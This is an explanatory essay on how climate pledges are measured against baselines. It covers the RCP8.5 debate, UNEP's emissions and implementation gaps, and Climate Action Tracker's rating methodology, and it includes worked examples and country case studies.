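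In *Nature* in 2020, Hausfather and Peters objected to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual", arguing that researchers should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They found that total CO2 emissions under RCP8.5 since 2005 were within 1% of the historical record, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match of the four scenarios for current and stated policies up to 2050. Hausfather and Peters replied that RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 were closer to expected fossil fuel emissions. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), Schwalm and colleagues maintained that RCP8.5 agreed best with total CO2 emissions up to 2050.

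Running totals are slow to show a change of course, so a match within 1% is not decisive. Suppose a scenario has emissions rising by 1 a year, from 100 to 115 over fifteen years. Actual emissions follow it for seven years and then stay at 107. In the last year they are 7% below the scenario, but the two totals differ by only 2%. The total is a reasonable measure for warming up to 2050, since carbon dioxide builds up in the air, but it is a poor guide to where emissions are heading. When researchers applied the same test to the newer scenarios that replaced the RCPs, two mid-range ones matched much better than the successor of RCP8.5.

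The two sides also meant different things by "business as usual". RCP8.5 assumes no climate policy, while Schwalm and colleagues used the phrase for a projection that includes existing policies, according to *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, TABLE's summary of their paper. If a no-policy scenario best matched emissions under current policies, either those policies had achieved very little or the scenario underestimated emissions without them.

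Emissions since then have supported the critics' view. McSweeney and colleagues report that growth in global emissions flattened after the early 2010s, and that emissions have been closer to RCP4.5 for the past decade. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, set out the scenarios that climate modellers will use next. They write that emissions as high as those in the successor of RCP8.5 "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Their Medium scenario extends current policies. In their High scenario, governments roll those policies back, but the warming effect is still lower than in the old high-end scenario.

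How much credit climate policy deserves for lower projected warming depends on the baseline. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that the Medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. That is 1.7°C less than under RCP8.5, but only 0.7°C less than the average of the no-policy scenarios in a large database, which is about 3.5°C. They prefer the average as a baseline, but admit that nobody can know where the world was heading. They also think 0.7°C may be slightly too low, because modellers built most of those scenarios after clean energy had already become cheaper, so the no-policy baseline includes some past success.

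The climate scientist Chris Smith told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 was plausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible by slowing its emissions. Critics doubt how much of this change is due to policy. Guided Civic Revival's blog post *How different are RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 climate change impacts?* calls it revisionist history to name climate policy as the main reason. Two energy researchers argued in 2017 that the coal use in RCP8.5 was exceptionally unlikely, which supports the critics. Hausfather and colleagues concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been very plausible, but think that a doubling was.

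As Pakistan's projection illustrates, almost any pledge looks ambitious when measured against a baseline from the top of the range. Readers can't tell from the label "no climate policy" whether a baseline comes from the top, the middle or the bottom.

### Why one central forecast misleads

Taking the middle of the range is better, but it still discards information that affects the value of a pledge. Suppose a government promises to emit no more than 100 million tonnes. Its BAU emissions, with existing policies included, will turn out to be either 90 or 110, with equal chances. The central estimate is 100, so the pledge seems to have no depth. But if BAU is 110, the government has to cut 10, and if it is 90, it doesn't have to do anything. The expected cut is the average of 10 and 0:

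**expected required cut = ½ × (110 − 100) + ½ × 0 = 5**

The result changes if another country can buy the unused room and emit more.

| BAU turns out to be | Change in world emissions, spare room unused | Change in world emissions, spare room sold and used |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | −10 | −10 |
| 90 | 0 | +10 |
| Average | −5 | 0 |

Trading the surplus brings the expected cut back to zero, the same as under the central estimate. If buyers used only a tenth of the surplus, the expected cut would be 4.5.

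The expected cut of 5 is only an illustration and depends on several assumptions. One is that the government keeps its promise when BAU is high, which is when doing so is most costly. If it gave up half the time, the expected cut would fall to 2.5. Another is that BAU has an even chance of reaching 110. EIA's projections for the United States were too high far more often than too low. If the same were true here, and BAU had only a one in five chance of reaching 110, the expected cut would be 2.

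A wider range of forecasts can make a pledge look more ambitious by this method. If BAU were equally likely to be 80 or 120, the same target of 100 would have an expected cut of 10. An analyst could therefore flatter a government by exaggerating the uncertainty. Some weak targets would still have an expected cut of zero, as the Kyoto limits for Russia and Ukraine did in Victor and colleagues' analysis, where all six scenarios ended in a surplus.

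Analysts also have no agreed way to assign probabilities to emissions scenarios. *Probabilistic projections of baseline twenty-first century CO2 emissions* reports no consensus on how likely different levels of future emissions are. Van Vuuren and colleagues decline to attach probabilities to their scenarios and describe plausibility as a subjective judgment. A scenario's rank among published scenarios does not give its probability either. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that RCP8.5's place in the top tenth of scenarios did not give it a one in ten chance of coming true, because modellers had not designed the scenarios to be equally likely.

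Analysts can avoid inventing probabilities for forecasts by measuring a pledge against each one. EIA (2023) projected that US energy emissions in 2030 would be between 25% and 38% below 2005, depending on assumptions about growth, fuel prices and the cost of clean technology. A target of 30% below 2005 would require additional cuts in some of these cases and none in others. Readers learn more from seeing this than from a single comparison with the middle case.

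Uncertainty about policy matters as much as uncertainty about the economy. A current-policies projection assumes that governments will keep their current laws, but they may not. Hausfather and colleagues point to the Trump administration's efforts to repeal climate policies, hold back clean energy and keep coal plants running. EIA modelled a case without the rules that limit carbon emissions from power plants and vehicles, and found that the United States would burn more coal, gas and petroleum.

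A pledge that only matches current policies may therefore still reduce emissions by making those policies harder to abandon. Suppose the invented country had pledged 120 million tonnes, exactly its current-policies projection, and that repealing its climate laws would raise emissions to the no-policy level of 140. If there is a one in four chance that a later government would try to repeal them, and the pledge would prevent it, the pledge cuts expected emissions by 5 million tonnes even though its measured depth is zero.

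Whether analysts should use a baseline in which a government weakens its climate policies depends on whether the pledge would prevent that. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was about to miss its emissions limit, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement while rolling back its policies. A government determined to repeal its climate laws can usually get out of the pledge too. A pledge more plausibly restrains a government that would like to weaken a few rules quietly but doesn't want other countries to see it break its word.

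## Do present pledges go beyond current policies?

Some governments have pledged far deeper cuts than their policies will deliver, and others have pledged less than they will probably achieve without doing anything new. To tell them apart, analysts compare each NDC with a current-policies projection. When the projection is above the pledge, they call the difference the implementation gap:

**implementation gap = projected emissions under current policies − pledged emissions**

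The gap between a pledge and current policies is calculated with the formula for depth, using current policies as the baseline. A large gap can therefore mean either that a government has promised a great deal and only begun to act, or that it made a promise and then repealed the policies behind it. A negative gap means that current policies would overachieve the pledge by bringing emissions below the pledged level.

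### Why adding up the pledges misstates the total

Suppose three countries have made pledges for 2030, in millions of tonnes:

| Country | Pledge | Projection under current policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 460 | 60 |
| B | 700 | 650 | −50 |
| C | 300 | 310 | 10 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,420 | 20 |

A and C need to cut another 70 million tonnes between them to meet their pledges. The gap between the totals is only 20 million tonnes because B is on course to emit 50 million tonnes less than it pledged, but that does not help A and C cut. If all three met their pledges, they would emit 1,350 million tonnes rather than the pledged total of 1,400 million, because B is heading for 650 million.

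To correct for this, analysts replace any pledge above the country's projection with the projection itself before adding up. The gap then becomes 70 million tonnes. The correction assumes that B neither uses its spare room nor sells it. If B sold all 50 million tonnes to A and C under Article 6, those two together would have to cut only 20 million, and the uncorrected total would be right.

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares pledges with projections every year. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* drew on the NDCs that governments had submitted or announced by the end of September 2025. For the G20, whose members produce about three-quarters of the world's emissions, the report estimated that current policies would leave emissions in 2030 about 2 billion tonnes above the unconditional targets. Correcting for overachievement raised the gap to 3–4 billion tonnes, and including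 the conditional targets added another 0.5 billion.

The members on course to beat their targets would together emit 1–2 billion tonnes less than those targets allowed in a single year. The surplus under Kyoto, known as "hot air", was 2.2 billion tonnes a year. Governments could sell that surplus immediately because it came as tradable units, whereas a country today must first find a project and a buyer.

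Even the corrected gap may be too low, because it uses one central projection for each country and so leaves out the chance that a country now on track will miss its pledge. But projections that are too high, as the American ones were for many years, make the gap look larger than it is.

UNEP put the global gap between current policies and pledges in 2030 at about 5 billion tonnes for unconditional targets (range 3–8) and 7 billion with conditional ones (range 5–9). Both figures were about 2 billion tonnes higher than a year earlier, entirely because of the United States. Its government had reversed climate policies, which raised projected US emissions for 2030 by a billion tonnes and moved them further from its pledge.

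### How the gap narrowed in 2026

A year later, the gap between pledges and current policies appeared to have shrunk. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), a newspaper account of UNEP's 2026 report, the main reason was that UNEP no longer counted the American pledge. Because the United States had left the Paris Agreement, UNEP used the country's current-policies projection instead, which reduced the American gap to zero. Apart from this change, governments had made little progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

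The 2025 figures show how much this matters. UNEP noted then that leaving out the American pledge would add 2 billion tonnes to the emissions expected under all pledges. The table applies that to the unconditional targets, in billions of tonnes:

| | Current policies | Pledges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030, with the US pledge | 58 | 53 | 5 |
| 2030, without it | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 2035, with the US pledge | 54 | 48 | 6 |
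| 2035, without it | 54 | 50 | 4 |

The gap shrinks by 2 billion tonnes in both years because the world has promised less, not because any country emits less. The gap in projected warming also shrank. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.8°C under current policies and 2.3–2.5°C if governments met their NDCs in full. In 2026 the figure for current policies was still 2.8°C, but the figure for NDCs had risen to 2.6°C. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026), Anne Olhoff, one of the report's authors, attributed the rise to the American withdrawal and upward revisions of past emissions.

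UNEP is better known for a different figure, the emissions gap, which compares pledges with a path that meets a temperature goal. That gap has also changed for reasons unrelated to pledges. In 2025, UNEP put the 2035 gap at 22 billion tonnes, assuming that governments met their conditional targets and measuring against a path with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C. In 2026 it put the gap at 16 billion, but it had changed the path, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reprints UNEP's summary. The old path assumed deep cuts from 2020, which did not happen. The new one starts in 2025 and lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C before it returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Against the old path, the gap would have grown to 25 billion.

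The new path requires emissions to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035. Governments' pledges would cut them by 11–15%, well short of even the 24% required by the easier path for staying below 2°C.

### Who is on track, and for what

In 2025 UNEP judged that seven G20 members would probably meet their unconditional 2030 targets with existing policies, and that nine were off track or uncertain. In 2026 only six were likely to do so, according to Mail & Guardian: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. None of the six belongs to the G7, the group of rich industrial democracies.

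A country is on track if its projected emissions are below its pledge. That can result from strong policies or a weak pledge, so this is not necessarily a list of climate leaders. Downs and colleagues made the same objection about treaties with high compliance. Some countries did get closer by acting, however. UNEP credits a few G20 members with substantially narrowing their gaps, so that existing measures now bring their targets within reach.

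G20 members on course to beat their 2030 targets could have tightened them in the new round of NDCs. No G20 member had done so by September 2025, and only Mexico had by the 2026 report.

The 2035 targets are a more up-to-date test, because governments had recent projections when they wrote them. By late 2025 ten G20 members had submitted or announced one, and UNEP found that every new G20 pledge was stricter than that country's 2030 pledge. On paper, this is the progression expected under the Paris Agreement. Yet several of the new targets allowed emissions as high as current policies would produce, or higher, which can happen when the earlier target was loose enough.

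Together, the G20's 2035 targets were about 2.8 billion tonnes a year below emissions under current policies, with a range of 1.8 to 5.9 billion. Brazil and the United States contributed most. If removing the American pledge takes out 2 billion tonnes here too, less than a billion remains in the central estimate, and Brazil accounts for a large part of that. All G20 members except Argentina, Saudi Arabia and the United States have since submitted 2035 targets, so this sum is out of date. There is no sign in the 2026 warming figures that the later targets changed it much.

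### Climate Action Tracker's substitution rule

Climate Action Tracker, a research project that follows the climate policies of about 40 countries, estimates how much the world would warm if governments kept their promises. Climate Action Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026), published in November, gives four scenarios:

| Scenario | What governments do | Warming by 2100 |
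|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Continue with current policies | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4) |
| 2030 and 2035 targets only | Also meet their NDC targets | 2.6°C (2.1–3.2) |
| Pledges and targets | Also meet submitted or binding long-term targets | 2.1°C (1.7–2.6) |
| Optimistic | Meet every announced target, including net zero | 1.9°C (1.5–2.4) |

The second row uses a rule similar to the correction for the three countries. If a 2030 or 2035 target allows more emissions than current policies are projected to produce, Climate Action Tracker uses the projection instead, so loose targets cannot raise the estimate. Without this rule, the estimate would include emissions that countries like B are not expected to produce. With enough such countries, the pledge scenario could show more warming than the current-policy scenario.

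With the rule in place, the 0.1°C difference between the first two rows measures only the extra effort that NDCs call for. That is small next to the ranges, which span more than a degree, but much of the uncertainty is common to both scenarios. If the climate is more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the central estimate assumes, both figures go up. The difference is therefore more certain than either figure, though rounding matters for a difference this small.

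The rule can mislead readers who see only the headline, because it puts an overachieving country's low emissions into a scenario named after targets. An empty pledge can then seem to have helped bring warming down to 2.6°C. The rule also assumes that the country's policies will last, although a government could repeal them and emit up to the pledged level without breaking its pledge.

Some year-to-year changes in the estimates do not reflect policy. The estimate for current policies rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C mostly because Climate Action Tracker updated its historical data and refined its projections. The American exit accounts for 0.06–0.07°C in the scenario that includes long-term targets, and Climate Action Tracker had already counted it in 2025. UNEP's 2026 report gives a similar figure for the exit, but this is not independent confirmation because the report used Climate Action Tracker's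 data. The two sets of warming figures are also not directly comparable, because UNEP's are the levels that the world has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker's are central estimates.

Long-term targets lower estimated warming by another 0.5°C, five times as much as the NDCs for 2030 and 2035. Most of the reduction from present pledges therefore depends on targets for the middle of the century, when today's governments will no longer be in office.

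### Russia

Russia pledges in its NDCs to bring emissions down to 70% of their 1990 level by 2030, counting the carbon that its forests absorb, and to 65–67% by 2035. In UNEP's comparison, the 2035 target is 175 million tonnes stricter than the 2030 target.

Russia's emissions in 2008–2012 averaged 67% of its Kyoto base year, so by that measure it reached its 2035 level more than twenty years early. The two calculations differ slightly, since the Kyoto figure leaves out forests and the NDC includes them at their greatest possible absorption. Including them makes the pledge easier to meet, because Russia's forests and soils, by its own inventory, absorb much more than they did in 1990.

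Russia's emissions fell in 2025, according to preliminary data reported by NDTV. Russia could let them rise a good deal without breaking its pledge. The surplus that began with the collapse of Soviet industry has carried over from one treaty to the next, though this time without any allowances.

### Türkiye

Türkiye measures its pledge against its own business-as-usual projection of 1,178 million tonnes in 2030, and has promised to stay 41% below that, at 695 million. Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma found that an earlier version of this projection was more than 50% too high. Türkiye now emits roughly 600 million tonnes a year, so the pledge allows emissions to grow by about 16%.

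Türkiye's pledge is looser in form than Russia's but less clearly empty, because Türkiye's emissions are rising. NDTV reports that the country had the world's second-largest increase in 2025, after the United States. If its emissions grew by more than about 3% a year, they would pass 695 million tonnes by 2030. UNEP expects them to stay below that level.

The government has set a limit of 643 million tonnes for 2035, which is lower than its limit for 2030. In 2023 it said that emissions would peak by 2038 at the latest. If they peak that late, they would still be rising in 2035, so meeting the 2035 limit would require emissions below 643 million tonnes in 2030 as well. The 2030 limit would then be at least 50 million tonnes above the emissions the government plans for. The 2035 limit is stricter, but it still allows emissions about 7% above today's.

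### India

India promised to cut its emissions per unit of GDP to 45% below the 2005 level by 2030. The government reports a 36% cut by 2020, an average fall of 2.9% a year. The table extends that trend and compares it with the pledge, assuming that GDP grows by 6.5% a year from 2020.

| Yearly fall in emissions per unit of GDP, 2020–2030 | Cut from 2005 by 2030 | Total emissions in 2030 compared with 2020 |
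|---|---|---|
| 2.9%, as in 2005–2020 | 52% | 39% higher |
| 1.5%, just enough for the pledge | 45% | 61% higher |

India could progress at half its current pace and still meet its pledge. The trend is only a rough substitute for a current-policies projection, but UNEP also expects India to meet its target while its total emissions keep rising, according to Mail & Guardian. Preliminary data show a small fall in emissions in 2025, but this does not change that outlook.

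This test shows that India's pledge does not require it to go beyond its current policies, but not that the pledge is too weak. Indians emit less than half the world average per person, so a pledge that allows their emissions to grow may be reasonable.

### China

China promised that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak before 2030. It has also promised to cut its total greenhouse gas emissions to 7–10% below their peak by 2035, "striving to do better". Until recently the first pledge looked like a modest constraint, because projections showed emissions growing until 2030. In 2025 UNEP reported that, under current policies, emissions would now peak around 2025 and then fall by 0.3–1.4 billion tonnes by 2030, mainly because renewable power was growing faster than demand for electricity.

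The same projections show China's emissions falling by about another billion tonnes between 2030 and 2035, to roughly 1.3–2.4 billion tonnes below the peak. If the peak is about 15 billion tonnes, the 2035 pledge requires a fall of 1.05–1.5 billion. Most of the projected range therefore meets or exceeds the strict end of the pledge, as the World Resources Institute also expects.

The peak is less certain than this suggests. According to NDTV, preliminary data show that China's emissions rose again in 2025. If they keep rising for a few years, the peak will be higher, and so will China's 2035 target, because the pledge is a percentage of the peak. The current-policies test would then involve comparing a higher projection with a looser pledge.

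China is also where "requires nothing new" is most misleading. The projection fell because the government and Chinese companies had invested heavily in clean energy. According to Mail & Guardian, UNEP's 2026 report reviewed more than 220 evaluations of climate policies and found that electricity-sector policies cut emissions by an average of 9% compared with a counterfactual without them. Chinese policy has probably reduced emissions substantially, but the 2035 pledge adds little to it.

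### Why governments promise less than they expect to do

Poorer countries most often give development as their reason. A government that has yet to connect homes and factories to reliable power does not want an international pledge to prevent it from doing so. Energy security is a related reason. Climate Action Tracker (2025) reports that China, India and Indonesia continue to add coal power and describe fossil fuels as essential to their security of supply.

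A second reason is caution. Forecasts of emissions are often wrong by a quarter, and a government gets more blame for missing a target than praise for setting a hard one. Canada's Kyoto target looked feasible at signing but became an embarrassment, and Canada left the protocol. Leaving some room is therefore sensible, but caution cannot explain a margin as wide as Russia's.

The Paris rules may also reward under-promising. Each NDC must go beyond the last, so a government that pledges less than it can do now will find it easier to raise its pledge every five years. China's record fits this pattern. It says it met its 2020 target for carbon intensity three years early, and in 2024 it reached the wind and solar capacity it had promised for 2030.

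The 2030 pledges were loose partly because of luck. Since 2015, solar capacity has grown seven times faster than in UNEP's scenarios from that year, and total renewable capacity three times faster. Governments that wrote their 2030 pledges around 2020 could hardly have known how cheap clean power would be. This excuse is much weaker for their 2035 targets, which they set after the price had fallen.

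Critics reply that an easy target does harm even when the country beats it, because investors cannot learn from it how far the country expects to cut emissions. For example, a company may be deciding whether to build a coal plant meant to run for forty years. If the government pledges a billion tonnes more than it really expects to emit, the company may conclude that there is room for the plant when there will be little, and once it has built the plant it has a reason to lobby against closing it. UNEP judges that the new NDCs still give investors only limited signals, since most are unclear about how much finance each country needs, how each sector will change and how the government will carry out its plans.

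It is hard to establish how much the target itself matters to investors. Chinese firms built solar plants at record speed under a weak pledge because they had subsidies, cheap equipment and guaranteed customers. The United States made a deep pledge and then abandoned it. Investors probably pay more attention to laws and prices than to NDCs. If so, a loose target does less harm than critics fear. The harm is likely to be greatest where policy is unsettled and companies have little else to guide them.

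## How does Climate Action Tracker turn a pledge into a rating?

Comparing a pledge with current policies shows whether a government has promised anything new, but not whether it has promised enough. Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* describes how the project assesses this. The project gives each country one of five labels, from "Critically insufficient" to "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible". Two research organisations, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, have run the project since 2009, according to NewClimate Institute.

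Climate Action Tracker at first rated only targets, and only against each country's fair share, the effort the country owes under principles of equity. By 2021 this no longer worked well. Many fair-share studies would let some poorer countries keep emitting at high levels, but so little of the world's carbon budget was left that every country had to move towards zero. In rich countries the fair share could mean cutting emissions to around zero within a decade, which hardly any government could do at home. Rating targets also didn't show whether governments were acting on them. *Redefining climate action* explains that Climate Action Tracker therefore expanded the system in September 2021. It now rates a country's policies, its target against two benchmarks and, for some rich countries, the money it gives to cut emissions abroad.

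The labels changed too. Climate Action Tracker's *Equitable emissions reductions under the Paris Agreement* describes the earlier set of six, which had "Role model" at the top and "2°C compatible" in the middle. "Almost sufficient" now covers roughly the same range as "2°C compatible" did. The team also reviews countries' net-zero targets but leaves them out of the overall label because it expects near-term action to decide whether countries reach them.

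### From the pledge to tonnes

Climate Action Tracker first converts the pledge into tonnes of emissions, excluding land use and forestry. Forests may absorb a lot of carbon one year and release it in a fire the next, so the team prefers to judge emissions from fossil fuels, industry, farming and waste separately from forests.

Norway has promised to emit at least 55% less in 2030 than in 1990, when it emitted about 51 million tonnes. That would leave 23 million. Norway may count up to 1.6 million tonnes of carbon absorbed by its land towards the target, so it could emit about 24.5 million tonnes and still comply, which is a 52% cut excluding land use.

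Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021) gives rules for unclear pledges. If a government promises a range, such as 40–42%, the team usually rates the weaker end, because the government has committed to no more than that. If the range comes from uncertainty in converting the pledge, the team uses the middle. The ratings apply to 2030 targets, and the team analyses the new 2035 targets separately.

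Climate Action Tracker gives every country two target ratings. For a country that needs no outside help, the team compares the cuts the country plans at home with a modelled domestic pathway, which is the country's emissions path in a global model run that meets a temperature limit at least cost. It then compares the whole target, including any cuts the country pays for abroad, with the country's fair share. For a country that needs help, the team compares the conditional target with the domestic pathway and the unconditional target with the fair share. If a government has only one target, the team rates it against both. In 2021 the team rated Japan's single target "Almost sufficient" against the domestic pathway and "Insufficient" against the fair share.

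Climate Action Tracker gives a country's policies one rating. It usually compares the middle of its current-policies projection with whichever benchmark is more lenient for the country, because it does not expect a country to do more than its fair share without support.

### How global pathways become national ones

The models behind the domestic pathways cover energy, land use and the economy. They find the cheapest way for the whole world to stay within a given temperature limit, regardless of who should pay. The 2021 method drew on 414 scenarios from 13 models and excluded those that depend on more carbon removal than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) considers sustainable, such as more than 3.6 billion tonnes a year from new forests. Since September 2023 the team has used newer IPCC scenarios, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Modelled domestic pathways*.

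The scenarios in the 2021 collection give emissions for five world regions, so the team has to divide each region's total among its countries:

1. Adjust each scenario to match the emissions recorded in 2015.
2. Assume that each country's emissions per unit of GDP move steadily from their 2015 level to the regional level in 2100.
3. Multiply by the country's projected GDP, and share out the region's emissions in proportion to the results.
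4. For farming, where emissions do not follow GDP, let each country keep its 2015 share of the region's emissions.
5. Take the middle result of all the scenarios that meet a given temperature limit as the country's threshold for that limit.

Suppose a region has two countries, and a 1.5°C scenario allows it to emit 150 million tonnes in 2035, excluding farming. By 2100, the region emits 0.1 tonnes per unit of GDP.

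| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2015 (million tonnes) | 200 | 100 |
| GDP in 2015 | 100 | 100 |
| Emissions per unit of GDP in 2015 | 2 | 1 |
| Emissions per unit of GDP in 2035 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| GDP in 2035 | 120 | 200 |
| Emissions before scaling (million tonnes) | 119 | 116 |
| Share of the region's 150 million tonnes | 76 | 74 |

Country A has to cut its emissions by 62% and Country B by 26%. If Country B's GDP reached only 120, its share would fall to 56 million tonnes and Country A's would rise to 94 million. Growth forecasts, which governments can use to inflate a BAU projection, therefore affect these shares too, although governments do not write the forecasts used here. Country A also benefits from its past emissions, because its share would be smaller if it had emitted only 100 million tonnes in 2015.

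Climate Action Tracker warns that the pathways are too lenient on rich countries. The models behind them keep fossil fuels in use longer than is necessary according to detailed studies of single sectors, and they rely heavily on forests and other land in poorer regions to absorb carbon. The team therefore treats the 1.5°C domestic pathway as the least a rich country should do.

### How the fair-share range works

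Governments have never agreed on what a fair contribution would be, so the team collects published studies that have tried to calculate one. Its 2021 list has 40 entries. It used 21 in full and two in part, and left out 17, six of them because they allowed too many emissions in 2050. Each study belongs to one of seven categories:

- responsibility for past emissions
- capability or need, often measured by income
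- equal emissions per person
- equal total emissions per person over time
- responsibility, capability and need together
- equal cost relative to GDP
- staged schemes, in which groups of countries take on different commitments

Each category has equal weight, however many studies it contains. If ten studies use equal emissions per person and two use responsibility, each of the two counts five times as much as each of the ten. The team then drops the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted results, and the rest form the country's fair-share range.

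To link the range to warming, the team asks what would happen if every country chose a target at the same relative position in its own range. In a world of two countries with ranges of 40–140 and 200–300 million tonnes, targets a fifth of the way up from the strict end would be 60 and 220 million tonnes, or 280 million in total. If 280 million is the most the world can emit while keeping warming below 2°C, any target in the lowest fifth of its country's range is compatible with 2°C.

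Some of the studies contain a BAU projection because they define a country's duty as a cut below a reference path. The team's own calculations in 2021 used a reference labelled as combining the middle-of-the-road scenario with RCP8.5, a high emissions path that researchers dispute as a picture of business as usual. A higher reference can make a rich country's fair share stricter and a poor country's looser. Suppose a rich and a poor country would each emit 100 million tonnes, the world can afford 100 million in total, and the rich country owes 80% of the cut. The rich country may then emit 20 million tonnes and the poor one 80 million. If the reference is 150 million each, they must cut 200 million between them, which leaves the rich country with minus 10 million and the poor one with 110 million. The reference has limited influence on the range, since studies based on equal emissions per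 person do not need one.

Climate Action Tracker also uses BAU projections to fill gaps in its global totals. The countries it rates produced 81% of the world's emissions in 2010, excluding land use, according to its *Global emissions and temperature*. For the other countries, it either estimates the effect of the NDC with a separate tool or assumes a BAU path. For deforestation, it starts from BAU and subtracts the cuts that governments have proposed. These assumptions affect its projections of global warming, not its country ratings.

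### From comparisons to a label

The team gives each target and policy rating the label for the warming that would follow if all countries did likewise.

| Label | Warming if all countries did likewise |
|---|---|
| 1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible | Held to about 1.5°C |
| Almost sufficient | Below 2°C, but not well below |
| Insufficient | 2–3°C |
| Highly insufficient | 3–4°C |
| Critically insufficient | Above 4°C |

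Climate Action Tracker sets its 2, 3 and 4°C limits so that the world would have a two-thirds chance of staying below each temperature. Before 2021 it used an even chance, so the limits are now stricter.

Climate Action Tracker rates climate finance separately, and only for industrialised countries. The team compares each country's contributions with thresholds derived from the rich countries' promise of $100 billion a year to developing countries. It also considers whether the contributions are rising, what the government has promised for the future, and whether it still funds fossil fuels abroad. It excludes private money and any project in which climate is not a main aim. Because results depend heavily on the definition of finance, with Germany and Japan doing much better if low-interest loans count alongside grants, the team rates countries on the middle of a range.

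The team combines the ratings in three steps. It takes the better of the fair-share and finance ratings, averages that with the rating against the domestic pathway, and then averages the result with the rating for policies. Where a country falls between two labels, it gets the poorer one. Numbering the labels from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) makes the arithmetic visible:

| | Norway | Türkiye |
|---|---|---|
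| Target against fair share | 3 | 1 |
| Climate finance | 3 | Not enough information |
| Better of the two | 3 | 1 |
| Target against domestic pathway | 5 | 1 |
| Average for targets | 4 | 1 |
| Policies | 4 | 2 |
| Overall average | 4 | 1.5 |
| Overall label | Almost sufficient | Critically insufficient |

### Norway

Norway's 2035 target, a cut of 70–75% from 1990 emissions, is one of the few that meet the 1.5°C domestic pathway. Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2025) estimates that the target would bring emissions, excluding land use, to 14–17 million tonnes, below the pathway's threshold of 21 million. Current policies would leave emissions at about 32 million tonnes, 38% below 1990, so the target is 15–18 million tonnes lower.

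The fair-share standard would require Norway's emissions to be below minus 25 million tonnes in 2035, so even if Norway stopped emitting altogether, it would still be responsible for 25 million tonnes of cuts in other countries. Norway gives more climate finance, relative to its obligations, than any other country Climate Action Tracker assesses. In 2021 it promised to double its finance to 14 billion kroner by 2026, and it had passed that by 2022. Climate Action Tracker's *Norway* still rates its contribution "Insufficient", partly because Norway has not set a new goal and keeps investing in fossil fuels.

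The target may also require smaller domestic cuts than it seems to. Norway plans to count carbon absorbed by its forests, without saying how much, and to buy carbon credits "if deemed necessary". Carbon Market Watch's *Leaning on uncertainty* (2026) quotes the climate ministry as expecting to need credits worth 3–8% of 1990 emissions, or about 1.5 to 4 million tonnes, if its current plans materialise. The 3% is probably for a 70% cut and the 8% for a 75% cut, the two ends of the target. Domestic emissions would then be about 18 million tonnes in both cases, still below the threshold. If Norway aimed for 17 million and bought credits for 4 million, its domestic emissions would be 21 million, right at the threshold.

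### Türkiye

Türkiye's target allows more emissions than its policies are likely to produce. The government has promised to emit 466 million tonnes less in 2035 than a BAU projection of 1,109 million tonnes that it has not explained. That projection is more than twice the 483 million tonnes Türkiye emitted in 2023, with land use included in both figures. The government had earlier projected 1,178 million tonnes for 2030, which now looks too high given its lower projection for 2035.

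Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* (2026) converts the target to 694 million tonnes without land use and compares it with the other yardsticks:

| | Emissions in 2035 (million tonnes, without land use) |
|---|---|
| Target | 694 |
| Current policies | 551–641 |
| 1.5°C domestic pathway | 278 |
| 1.5°C fair share | About 265 |

The target is 53–143 million tonnes above projected emissions under current policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Türkiye* has since raised the projection to 7–25% above the 2018 level, or about 567–662 million tonnes, but even the top of that range is below the target. CGS (2026), from the University of Maryland center that also assessed Pakistan's pledge, similarly found that the target allows emissions to rise significantly from current levels.

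The two 1.5°C benchmarks are nearly the same for Türkiye, so Climate Action Tracker expects the country to get onto a 1.5°C path largely with its own money. For Norway, the benchmarks are 46 million tonnes apart, which is almost as much as the country emitted in 1990.

Türkiye's policies have a better label than its targets, which shows how the system penalises under-promising. If the government pledged exactly the emissions it expects from its policies, both target ratings would probably rise to "Highly insufficient", the label its policies already have, and so would the overall label, even though emissions would not change. A government can also gain by over-promising, because targets make up half of the overall label. A country with "Insufficient" policies and targets could raise its overall label to "Almost sufficient" by announcing targets compatible with 1.5°C, before passing any laws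 to meet them.

### Is the fair-share range neutral?

Giving each category equal weight is a judgement about fairness. Capability appears by name in three of the seven categories and equal emissions per person in two, so the division into categories favours some principles over others. Cutting off the extremes treats unusual views of fairness as errors, although they may be right. The range also leaves out some views, including what present generations owe to later ones and the emissions caused by imported goods. Counting imported emissions could matter a great deal for rich importers, because Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto targets had not reduced countries' carbon footprints.

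The Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD, 2023) quotes a report that contrasts two responses to this problem. Some researchers average many approaches, as Climate Action Tracker in effect does, while others exclude those they consider contrary to international environmental law. Excluding approaches gives a clearer principle but requires someone to decide what the law requires. *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* points out that a country's fair share depends not only on ethical choices but also on uncertain science, such as how strongly temperatures respond to emissions.

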